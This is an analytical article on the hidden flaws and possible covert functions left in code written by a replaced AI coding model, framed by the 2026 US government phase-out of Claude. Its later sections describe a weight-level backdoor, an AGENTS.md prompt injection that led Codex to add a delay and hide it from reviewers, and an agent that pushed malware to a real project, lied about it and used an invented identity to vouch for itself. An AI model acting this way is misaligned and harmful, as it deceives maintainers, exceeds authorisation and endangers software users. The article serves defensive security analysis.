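# Taking Over Code Written by a Replaced AI Model: Hidden Flaws and Covert Functions

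## What stays behind when an organisation changes its AI model

Many organisations now have part of their software written by coding agents, which are AI models with tools that let them read, write, run and test code over many steps. An organisation may later change the model because a better one has come out, the price has risen, or a government forbids it to keep using the supplier. The new model then takes over the work, but what the old model wrote stays in the codebase, which is all the source code of the organisation's software, with its tests, build scripts and change history. The old model's code keeps running, and any flaws in it remain until somebody finds and fixes them.

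### The phase-out of Claude in the US government

The US government made a very large change of this kind in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its contract with the Department of Defense to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out what they already had, according to the law firm Taft's bulletin *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American firm.

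Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, issued the detailed instructions in a memo of March 6. She gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, and contractors the same time to stop using them on defence work. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* adds that only she could grant exemptions, for critical missions with no workable alternative. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that a second, nearly identical memo of April 2 moved the deadline to September 29, but that the Air Force Research Laboratory wanted its own contractors to finish by September 1.

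Programmers changed tools quickly. Within days of the president's order, a Treasury spokesman said that roughly 100 of the department's engineers had been coding with Anthropic's products and that the move to alternatives had "proceeded easily". The engineers were now using OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and testing xAI's Grok, FedScoop reported in *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The Secret Service had generated code with Claude through an application that offers a choice of models. The agency's chief information officer, Chris Kraft, called the models "easy to change out" in FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic's Claude*.

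Removing Claude looked harder where people had used it to build something that others relied on. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters report of March 4, concerned Maven Smart Systems, the platform that the contractor Palantir supplies to the military for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that Palantir or its users had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of them expected that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software.

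A later Reuters report, carried by Military Times, said that some Pentagon staff were putting off replacing Claude because they were still using it to create workflows. The amount of Claude-made material in those offices therefore kept growing after the order to remove Claude. Certification time may also make organisations reluctant to rebuild such systems. In the same report, Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months.

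Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that by September 10 about 90% of the department's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others, and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on August 27 over the broader federal restrictions, but on September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A department spokesperson then announced that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar,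 confirmed this on American television and said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

Both statements come from parties with an interest in the change having gone well, and both are about the use of models. It is not publicly known whether Palantir kept, adapted or rewrote the workflows that came out of Claude Code.

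### The code that the orders passed over

Software can depend on an AI model in different ways. A program may call the model while it runs, for example to summarise a document. If the organisation removes the model, that part of the program stops working, so somebody notices. A programmer may also use the model as a tool, and can switch to another by choosing its name from a list. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the swap itself takes minutes, and the hard part is everything that people had built around the model.

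Code written by an AI model can keep running after the organisation stops using that model. If Claude writes a function that adds up an invoice, the function is text in a file, and a computer can run it for years without contacting Anthropic. An inventory of accounts, licences and calls to the model will therefore miss it.

The Pentagon's instructions relied on inventories of that kind. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked contractors to find and remove "all products and services provided by Anthropic". *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), which the large contractor General Atomics sent to its own suppliers, also referred to products. *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, collects the questions that contractors had to answer that summer. The longer questionnaires appear to have covered a contractor's own use of the models, its subcontractors'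 use, its future plans and the time it would need for removal. They also asked whether any deliverable was "powered by or integrated with" Anthropic technology. A cautious lawyer could stretch that phrase to cover code that Claude wrote last year, but its natural meaning is software that calls the model.

As of mid-October 2026, there appears to be no order or official guidance on code that Claude had already written. The closest is a warning in March from Taft, a private law firm, that contractors who had used Claude for "software builds" on defence contracts might need to disclose or unwind that work. The firm was advising on how to avoid false certifications, and cited no rule requiring contractors to take either step.

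In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, several trade associations told the appeals court that companies use Claude to write code at every level of their products. They argue that this code "cannot be cleanly extracted" afterwards, and that contractors often have no easy way of telling which lines Claude wrote. They could find no clear answer to whether Hegseth's original, wider ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic covered such code in products already shipping to commercial customers. The associations did not measure the difficulty, and their account needs some discounting because they wanted the court to see the ban as costly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Pentagon Sanctions Expose Enterprise AI's Emerging Vendor Risks* also calls the disentangling nearly impossible, again without a measurement. Still, the point about origin is easy to believe,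 because a line of code looks the same whoever wrote it, and a company that kept no provenance (a record of who or what wrote each part of the code, and when) has few ways to tell.

Whether it was a mistake to leave the finished code alone depends on what the government thought was wrong with Anthropic. If the problem was the company's contract terms, the finished code is harmless, because it gives the company no veto over how the military uses it. But Michael gave the court a further reason. In a declaration that the associations quote, he stated that the department was assessing whether Anthropic's models might contain technical exploits, perhaps embedded by foreign nationals. The associations replied that the department had produced no evidence of any. If the worry was sound, though, the code those models wrote would need inspecting at least as urgently as the models themselves, since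 it would still be running in October. The published instructions don't call for that inspection.

### How a coding agent's work enters a codebase

An agent's code goes through roughly the same steps as a human programmer's. The table shows these steps for a company that wants to let customers download their old invoices, from the first description of the feature to the working version. The last column lists what the old model may have written at each step besides the feature itself.

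| Step | What happens | What the old model may also have written |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A person describes the feature to the agent | The documentation that the agent reads to find its way around |
| Change | The agent edits existing files and adds new ones | The older code that it builds on |
| Automatic tests | A program runs the software on fixed inputs and compares the results with the expected ones | The tests, including the expected results |
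| Review | A person or another AI model reads the change and approves it or sends it back | The summary that the reviewer reads first, and sometimes the review |
| Merge | The company accepts the change into the codebase | The entry in the change history |
| Build | Scripts assemble the source code and any outside packages into a program that can run | The build scripts |
| Deployment | The company puts the new program into use | The deployment scripts and settings |

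Merging a change means accepting it into the codebase. Some companies require a colleague to read every change first, while others merge a change once the tests pass or a second model approves it. Unreviewed code is code that a company merged without a person having read it. Code that only another model approved is therefore still unreviewed, although the check may have improved it.

The last column of the table matters because the agent that wrote the code may also have written the tests meant to show that it works. If the agent misread the invoice task and assumed that any logged-in customer may fetch any invoice, it would build the feature that way and then write a test in which a logged-in customer asks for an invoice and receives it. The test would pass, and would pass again under the new model, because the code and the test share the same wrong assumption. Such a test could still catch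 a later change that breaks downloading, but not the original error.

This overlap exists at real companies. According to TechNet, some contractors use Claude to test the security and performance of products they already sell, including tests for government-required security certifications. Some also use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. If such a company drops Claude, it keeps Claude's code and the results of Claude's inspections, and it may have no other inspection to compare them with.

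Build scripts and documentation get less attention than either. A build script determines what goes into the finished program, so a fault there can alter the program even if its source code is correct. Documentation has no effect when the program runs, but the new model reads it to learn what the software is supposed to do. If the old model wrote that all logged-in customers may see all invoices, the new model may take this error for intended behaviour and leave it in place.

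### Hidden flaws, covert functions and dormant code

A *hidden flaw* is a defect that nobody responsible for the software knows of, whether or not anyone intended it. The invoice feature has one. It checks that the customer has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them, so any logged-in customer can read someone else's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address.

A *covert function* is behaviour that a person or model deliberately put into software and hid from those responsible for it. An example would be a login routine that accepts one fixed password for every account, in a file whose name suggests leftover test material. People fear that a misaligned model, one with aims its makers did not intend, could plant a covert function for later use, though nobody has documented a case in production software.

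*Dormant code* is present but does not run, or does no harm, under present conditions. If a company bills only in euros, a routine in its codebase that rounds yen amounts wrongly can go unused for years. The first customer billed in yen is its *trigger*, the input, date or condition that makes dormant code act. Most dormant code is ordinary, since any large program has parts for cases that have not come up yet.

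These terms overlap. The yen routine is both dormant and a hidden flaw, and the fixed password is a covert function that stays dormant until somebody types it. Nor can a reader reliably tell from the code whether a flaw was intended. The invoice feature would contain exactly the same lines if a model had omitted the ownership check deliberately. Someone taking over the codebase can find and fix the missing check but may never learn why it was missing. That makes it harder to decide where to look next, because an accident suggests looking for similar accidents, while a deliberate omission would suggest looking wherever the tests do not reach.

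### An example firm

The public accounts of the Claude phase-out give no indication of how much code engineers merged with the model, or how much of it a person read first. The Treasury's figure of 100 is a count of engineers, and an engineer with a coding agent may merge a little code or a great deal.

An invented firm with round numbers makes the calculations easier. Over 18 months, the example firm merged one million lines of code from its old model, in 10,000 files. People read a fifth of the code, leaving 800,000 lines unreviewed. That fifth is an assumption, not a survey finding, but a million lines in 18 months is about 56,000 a month, or some 2,600 every working day, so it is easy to see how reading falls behind.

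When the firm changes its model, the old model loses its access, the old supplier can no longer alter or withdraw anything the firm depends on, and all new code comes from elsewhere. But the million lines already written remain. If they contain one serious hidden flaw in every 10,000 lines (another invented figure), the firm still has 100 such flaws after the change. If the flaws are spread evenly through the code and the original readers caught none of them, 80 are in lines that no person has ever read.

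The new model also starts work on Tuesday. It will read and extend the million lines of existing code, and sometimes imitate them. What has the firm fixed by replacing the old model, and what has it left unchanged?

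## Finding out what the old model wrote and how much remains

The example firm knows that its old model wrote a million lines, but a real organisation has to find out how much code its model wrote, and where, before it can decide what to search, read or replace. The main record is the change history. Most organisations keep theirs in Git, a program that stores each change as a commit, with the author's name and e-mail address, the date and a short message.

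### The traces that agents leave

Many coding agents sign their work. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) looked for four kinds of signature in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub: the account that uploaded the change, the author's name, the author's e-mail address, and a "Co-authored-by" line in the commit message. For example, Claude leaves the address noreply@anthropic.com, and Cursor can appear as an author called "Cursor Agent". The study found signatures from 29 tools. Two of the researchers checked 100 attributions by hand and confirmed 99; the remaining project had gone offline. Because they worked from the same names and messages, the check shows only that their rules recognise signatures correctly. It can't establish who wrote the code or how many AI-written commits carry no signature.

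Some agents mark their work in places that are easy to lose. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance*, had to leave out OpenAI's Codex because it did not appear as the owner of its commits. This is a large omission because Codex accounts for 814,522 of the 932,791 changes in AIDev, a public dataset of changes that coding agents proposed on GitHub (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026, *Will It Survive*). AIDev identifies Codex partly by the name of the branch, the separate line of work on which the agent prepared the change. Git does not store that name in the commit, so an organisation that moves to another host without exporting its records of proposed changes may lose the best evidence that Codex was involved.

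A signature usually identifies the tool, not the model. Liu and colleagues had to group all versions of Claude under one name. Cursor lets its users choose among models from several suppliers, so "Cursor Agent" could mean any of them. An organisation removing one supplier's models also needs to know which model each team had selected and when. It may be able to reconstruct this from settings and invoices.

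### Mixed and unsigned work

In the same study, Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged changes credited to an agent in AIDev by reading their commits. The agent had made all the substantive edits in 67.1% of the changes, a person had made them all in 6.2%, and both had made some in 21.8%. The researchers could not classify the remaining 4.9%. Among the audited changes in their main analysis, the agent had done substantive work in 98.4% of those credited to Devin, but in only 82.8% of those credited to Copilot, Codex, Cursor or Claude Code. Developers work more closely with those four tools and often push their own corrections on top of the agent's code.

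AIDev also lists some AI-assisted changes as human. A later study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), examined 200 changes in the "human" group and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of an AI tool that the dataset had missed. The study could not count cases in which a developer accepted an inline suggestion or pasted code from a chat window, because neither leaves a trace in the history, so the true share of AI-written code in this group is probably higher.

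Later edits also make it harder to tell who wrote the code. Git can list the last commit that changed each line, but searching that list for commits with an agent's signature misses every line of the old model's code that somebody has since reformatted. In the lingo.dev project, one commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines because they were failing an automatic style check. It changed only names, values or formatting in 111 of them. Git would attribute all 128 lines to the restyling commit, although most of Devin's logic was still there.

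A better method is to start from the commit in which the agent added the lines and follow each line forward. Rahman and colleagues tested ways of doing this on 299 lines whose histories they had examined by hand. When they followed each line even if it moved or its file was renamed, 98.7% of the modifications they recorded were real. When they checked only the original line number, 35.9% were real, because a line added above shifts everything below it.

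Where an agent signs its commits by default, its code is easier to identify, so the trade associations' claim that contractors often cannot tell which lines Claude wrote is too pessimistic in those cases. Where signatures are missing, an organisation can treat everything it merged while the old model was in use as possibly the model's work. This includes a good deal of human code. For the example firm it would mean checking 18 months of changes, which is still a smaller task than checking the whole codebase.

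### How researchers measure survival

Survival is the share of lines still present a given time after the merge. Researchers usually count a line as gone the first time somebody changes or deletes it. They can't calculate survival by dividing the lines left by the lines added, because they have tracked some lines for a year and others for only a few months.

The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates S(t), the fraction of lines still unchanged at time t. S(t) is the product of (1 − d/n) over every period up to t, where n is the number of unchanged lines still under observation and d is the number of those modified during the period. If a team adds 1,000 lines and modifies 100 of them in the first month, S is 0.9. Observation then ends for 400 of the unchanged lines because the team merged them late. The team modifies 50 of the remaining 500 in the second month, so S falls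 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Dividing the 850 lines with no recorded change by the original 1,000 would have given 0.85, which treats the 400 unobserved lines as if none of them changed in the second month.

The hazard is the rate at which people or agents modify the remaining lines at a given moment. The hazard ratio here is the rate for agent-written code divided by the rate for human-written code. If the ratio is 0.8 and developers change 10 of every 1,000 remaining human-written lines this week, they change 8 of every 1,000 remaining agent-written lines. A ratio below 1 means that agent-written code lasts longer than human-written code.

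These measures track text, but someone taking over a codebase cares about behaviour. The restyled Devin lines, for example, count as gone. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used, 18.8% of the edits to a line's content changed only spacing. So more of an old model's logic may remain than a survival curve suggests.

### How long agents' code lasts

The later study by Rahman and colleagues is the most careful so far. They took 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged changes had added to 215 public repositories (a repository holds one project's files and history). All the changes dated from before August 2025, and the researchers tracked each line until the end of December, a period of at least five months. They excluded third-party code and automatically generated files, because projects replace these wholesale, which left about 644,000 lines. By the end of the year, developers or agents had modified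 20.1% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 21.5% of Devin's and 25.0% of the human lines.

So roughly four fifths of the agents' lines had not changed at all. That share matters more to an organisation taking over code than how agents compare with human programmers, but most of the research has been about the comparison, and published studies of it contradict one another. To find out why, Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis under 88 combinations of defensible choices, such as whether to count each line or each merged change once, and whether to compare code across all projects or only within the same one. They grouped the four tools that a developer directs as "human-supervised" agents and treated Devin, to which developers hand whole tasks, separately.

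| Code from | Kept longer than human code | No clear difference | Modified sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised agents (44 analyses) | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin (44 analyses) | 1 | 40 | 3 |

When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, they rarely got as many "kept longer" results for the supervised group as they did with the real labels, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to be modified than human lines in the same projects. For Devin, the shuffled labels produced "modified sooner" about as often as the real ones. But only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so the researchers could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or more, and a smaller difference in either direction may well exist.

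Code can survive for a long time without being good. Sawada and colleagues compared 508 agent-written files with 508 human-written files from the same 100 projects. The agents' files received about half as many later commits in the first month. The researchers note that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may never run in production. Either explanation would worry a new owner, because a flaw in a file nobody edits can remain as long as the file does.

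### Why the studies disagree

The result can depend heavily on a single contribution. One contribution by Devin to the project pdfme added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the dataset, and developers modified only 4.8% of the added lines. Devin's hazard ratio against human code was 0.90 with those lines included and 1.42 without them. Neither ratio differs reliably from 1, though either could have been mistaken for a finding.

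Such caution depends on how researchers calculate uncertainty. One commit often modifies hundreds of lines in the same project, so those lines are not independent evidence. Rahman and colleagues found that treating them as independent made the margins of error for Devin about 50 times too narrow. With that method, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects had the result "modified sooner". When they allowed for lines from the same project changing together, 3 of the 15 still had that result.

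Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends*, did allow for this. They followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and found no reliable overall difference in how fast agent code and human code was modified (a hazard ratio of 1.11, with a margin from 0.85 to 1.45). However, agent lines received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than human lines. The absolute gap was small. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

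Rahman and colleagues used the same design on their own data and also found no reliable overall difference, but their result on bug fixes depended on how they sorted the commits. Agent code needed less correction than human code (0.68) when they sorted mainly by keywords in the commit messages, but more (1.37) when language models classified each commit by purpose. Neither result was statistically reliable. The language models' labels matched those of human readers much better than the keyword labels did, which makes the higher figure more believable. Xia and Miller's finding still needs confirming on other projects.

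In their study, projects also had to modify agent code about 6% more, relative to human code, for every additional ten percentage points of changes they merged without review. This estimate is only just statistically significant, and projects that skip review probably differ in other ways too. Still, the example firm left four fifths of its code unread, so it can't assume it would do as well as a project with careful reviewers.

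The studies also disagree about who maintains the code. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code. Sawada and colleagues got a similar figure, 83.2%, by counting all later commits to files that agents had created. But Xia and Miller attribute nearly half of the modified agent lines to other agent commits. The difference between counting lines and counting commits doesn't explain this, because in Rahman and colleagues' data the agents' share is even smaller when measured in lines. Xia and Miller also counted any commit with an agent co-author line as the agent's, chose projects with sustained agent use and observed them later, all of which may have raised the agents' share.

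When an agent did modify agent-written code in Rahman and colleagues' data, it had almost always written that code itself. Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that changed Devin's code, half of them within three days of the merge. A change of model ends this self-maintenance. The loss may be small if people were doing most of the maintenance anyway, and the new model may take over the old one's share, but none of these studies followed code across a change of model.

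### How long known flaws stay

Liu and colleagues tracked flaws rather than lines of code. They ran static analysis, which checks source code for suspicious patterns without executing it, on the files before and after each of about 302,600 AI-signed commits from 6,299 public repositories. They counted a warning as an issue introduced by the AI tool if it appeared only after the commit and on a line the commit had changed, and they found 484,366 such issues.

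The researchers classed 89.3% of these issues as "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Another 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% (22,687) were security issues. The AI-signed commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed.

The researchers could trace 464,900 of the issues to the latest version of each project, and 22.7% of those were still there. Age made little difference, with 21.3% remaining among issues less than three months old and 22.8% among those more than nine months old. If developers kept finding and fixing issues at a steady pace, far fewer of the old ones should remain. The pattern suggests that developers fix most issues early or not at all, although the older commits also come from different tools and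 projects than the newer ones.

Individual cases show the same spread. A maintainer of Stirling-PDF removed an unused variable a day after Claude added it. In Firecrawl, Devin wrote code that used a variable that did not exist, which would crash that part of the program whenever it ran. The error stayed for 42 days. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request with no time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever if the other server doesn't answer. The request was still there when Liu and colleagues checked in 2026.

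Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand and found that 85.9% were real problems and that their tracking method had correctly labelled 84.8% as still present or removed. The rates they report imply that it labelled 9 of 48 surviving issues as removed and 6 of 51 removed issues as surviving. If the same error rates held across the whole dataset, the true share of surviving issues would be about 16% instead of 22.7%, though 99 cases are too few for a precise correction. On the other hand, the reported share could be too low, because they searched every branch of each project and some of the "removed" issues may never have reached the main version.

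Even a perfect count would include only flaws that a pattern-matching tool can recognise. The invoice feature that doesn't check who owns the invoice has no suspicious line, so a tool that looks for unsafe commands or undefined variables would probably pass it, and no warning would prompt anyone to fix it. Hidden flaws of this kind probably last longer than the ones in this study, but the study's data can't be used to measure how much longer.

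### What the example firm would still have

If the firm modifies or deletes its old code at a constant rate, a first estimate of the share left t years after the change of model is S(t) = 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life, the time in which the firm modifies or deletes half the lines. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) cites a median line life of about 2.4 years from a 2021 study by Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia. That figure is for code in general, not agents' code. The table is based on h = 2.4 years and the assumption that all million lines are still there on the day of the change.

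| Years after the change | Old model's lines left | Of these, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 866,000 | 692,000 |
| 1 | 749,000 | 599,000 |
| 2 | 561,000 | 449,000 |
| 3 | 420,000 | 336,000 |
| 5 | 236,000 | 189,000 |

Under a deadline like the Pentagon's 180 days, the firm would have removed the old model while about 87% of its code was still in place. The code's half-life is also longer than the 18 months the firm used the model. If the firm kept changing models every 18 months, 648,000 of the first model's lines would remain when the second model left, and 420,000 when the third did. By then the firm would be running code from several discontinued models at once.

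The formula probably underestimates how much code will remain, because the hazard is not constant. *CLSA* reports that Spinellis and colleagues found young lines the most likely to be changed or deleted in every project they studied. The agent code that Rahman and colleagues followed shows the same pattern. About 11% of the lines from supervised agents had changed after 30 days, while the formula predicts 2%. Only another 9% changed over the following months. Lines that survive the first weeks tend to stay, and most of the old model's lines are past that stage when a firm changes its model.

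A common way to describe a falling hazard is to add an exponent k below 1, so that S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k). Setting k = 1 gives the simple formula. With an invented value of k = 0.7 and the same half-life, a line that was nine months old at the change (the average if the firm merged code steadily) has a 53% chance of surviving another three years, against 42% under the simple formula. Its chance of surviving five more years is 38%, against 24%. The firm would have about 530,000 lines left after three years and 380,000 after five.

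Flaws may not disappear as fast as the old lines. The first section assumed 100 serious hidden flaws in the firm's million lines. If they disappeared at the same rate as the lines, 75 would remain after one year and 42 after three, by the simple formula. But a programmer can rewrite the line that fetches an invoice without adding the missing ownership check. The new model may also copy a flaw into new code before anyone removes the original.

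The half-life could be well off for a private company. Apart from the firm's invented numbers, all the figures here come from public projects, and researchers have followed agents' code for little more than a year. Rates also vary widely between projects. In one repository that Rahman and colleagues examined, wandb/weave, developers or agents had modified 17.2% of the lines from supervised agents and 93.2% of the human lines. In another, mini-qr, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%. The firm would do better to measure its own rate. It has 18 months of history, so it can track the lines that the old model added in the first few months and count how many remain.

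## What may be hidden in the code, and how strong the evidence is

A year after the change of model, the example firm would still have about 749,000 lines of the old model's code. Those lines could contain four kinds of problem, listed here from the best supported by evidence to the least. The old model may have made isolated mistakes. It may have repeated one mistake wherever the same kind of task came up. An outsider may have tampered with the model, or with something it read, so that it wrote insecure or malicious code. Or the model may have been misaligned and planted functions for its own ends.

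### Isolated mistakes

A coding agent can introduce a flaw by chance, so the same request may produce safe code on one attempt and unsafe code on the next. It can also break rules that nobody wrote down, such as which customers may see which invoices.

Such mistakes do reach merged code. Liu and colleagues found 22,687 security issues in public projects. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a laboratory test of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks from ten areas where security matters, such as databases and cryptography. With a neutral prompt, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code.

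The firm can't apply that 19% to its own files. CrowdStrike chose tasks where security mistakes were easy to make, and the model answered in one attempt, without running or testing the code. Newer models also wrote safer code on average in the same tests. But anyone who inherits a million lines of code, whether from a model or from people, should treat it as certain that some of them contain mistakes of this kind.

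### The same mistake throughout the code

Twenty programmers have different gaps in their knowledge. If one doesn't know that a program must check who owns an invoice, the others may still include the check. When one model writes all the code, its gaps can affect every part.

Suppose the example firm has 200 functions that fetch a customer's records, and each has a 5% chance of lacking the ownership check. On average, 10 of them will lack it, whoever wrote them. What changes is how far the real number may be from 10. Its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is

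√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

where n is the number of functions, p is the chance that any one of them is flawed, and ρ is the correlation between any two. If the mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is about 3, and the firm can expect between 4 and 16 flawed functions. With ρ = 0.1 it is already 14. With ρ = 1 it is 44, because the model either knows the rule and applies it 200 times or doesn't and gets all 200 wrong. A firm in that position is more likely to have no flaw of this kind at all, but if it has one, an attacker who discovers it can use it everywhere.

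A follow-up test by CrowdStrike gives some idea of how consistently a model repeats its flaws. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 several times for the same web application, a community site for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Every version had severe vulnerabilities. In one, the model built a sign-up form and an administrator's page but no check on who was logged in, so anybody could open the page and see the users' data. In 35% of the versions, the model protected passwords badly or not at all. The flaws were not always the same, which would put ρ for any particular flaw between 0 and 1. The researchers deliberately included many words they knew made this model's code worse, so the failure rate is not typical.

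A single model very likely repeats some of its mistakes across a codebase. It is much less clear how often this happens in production software, because there appears to be no published count.

### Interference by outsiders

An outsider could try to get a model to write code that its user didn't ask for, perhaps only under certain conditions. They could publish text containing bad examples in the hope that a developer will train the model on it. They could also alter the finished model or plant instructions in something it reads while it works.

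CrowdStrike's main experiment tested whether adding a few words irrelevant to the task can make a model's code less secure. The researchers varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each task. The neutral version described DeepSeek-R1 only as an assistant that generates code. Other versions added a client, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. With 121 wordings, 50 tasks and five attempts at each, the model answered 30,250 prompts. A second language model rated the security of every answer. A person independently rated 85 of the answers, and compared with those ratings, the second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

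When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share of vulnerable answers rose from 19% to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is 8.2 percentage points in absolute terms. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each wording produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones. If the neutral prompt also produced 250 and the answers were independent, the true increase could be from about 1 to 16 percentage points. CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings, and about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck even if none had an effect. It doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because the names that stood out are ones the Chinese authorities treat as sensitive.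 The researchers also asked for a football fan club's website, and its flaws were much milder than those of the Uyghur site.

None of this shows that anybody meant the code to be insecure. CrowdStrike doesn't know how DeepSeek trained the model, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught it to write bad code for particular groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have led it to associate certain names with something bad, and this may then have affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow lesson affects a model's behavior on unrelated tasks.

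The results also don't look like sabotage. Almost three quarters of the answers that mentioned Tibet were not vulnerable, so a saboteur could not have relied on the effect. The model also refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, often after planning the work in detail. Those refusals would have drawn attention to any plot. The experiment does show that a model's code can get worse for reasons that are unrelated to the task and that its user would not suspect.

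An attacker who can alter a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, can get a more reliable effect. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes one such technique, which the researchers call Lazarus. They changed fewer than ten neurons, small units of the model that had rarely been active, so that they detected a trigger and forced the model to output the attacker's command. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Until it appeared, the model behaved normally in standard safety tests.

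In Microsoft's demonstration, the agent ran a harmful command. An attacker with that much control could presumably also make it write a flaw into a codebase, and the flaw would remain after the firm dropped the model. But the attacker would need access to the stored weights, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, considers preparation sensible but says the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence".

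An attacker can plant instructions in a project's files without access to the model's weights. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how NVIDIA's red team, staff who attack systems to test them, built a malicious software package and included it in a small project. The package wrote instructions into a file that OpenAI's Codex treats as trusted guidance. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its summary for the human reviewer.

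OpenAI replied that this added little to the existing risk, since anyone who gets a malicious package into a project can already do harm. That is a fair answer about the immediate harm, but the agent's involvement matters to whoever takes over the code later. Deleting the malicious package would not delete the lines the agent had added to the project's own code, and the change history would attribute those lines to the agent.

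Criminals have begun to use the same kinds of files. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* (2026) reports that two waves of self-spreading malware hit software developers in May and June 2026. The first compromised more than 170 packages, and the second put backdoors, or secret ways in, into 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. The malware exploited configuration files belonging to the coding assistants Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor to get more chances to run. The malware did the damage itself, and SC Media's account does not suggest that the assistants wrote malicious code for it.

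Outsiders can therefore steer a coding agent into adding code and hiding it, and they already attack developers through the files around these agents. There is much less public evidence that anyone has used an agent to leave a lasting flaw in a company's own software, so although the risk is real, nobody can estimate how often this happens.

### Functions planted by a misaligned model

To plant a function for its own ends, a misaligned model would need an aim that outlasts the task, the skill to get the code past tests and reviewers, and some chance that it or another system could use the function later. Experiments have shown that some models can hide flaws in code when researchers instruct or train them to, but they have not shown that a model would choose to do so in ordinary work.

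Two incidents in the summer of 2026 affected real people and companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes one in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

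SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes the worst case. A Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project called myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the change would install malware. The agent removed the malicious part, said it had been left over from private testing, and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. It then used a second invented identity to vouch for the first. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his judgement, but then ran the code in isolation and confirmed what it did. The maintainer rejected the change.

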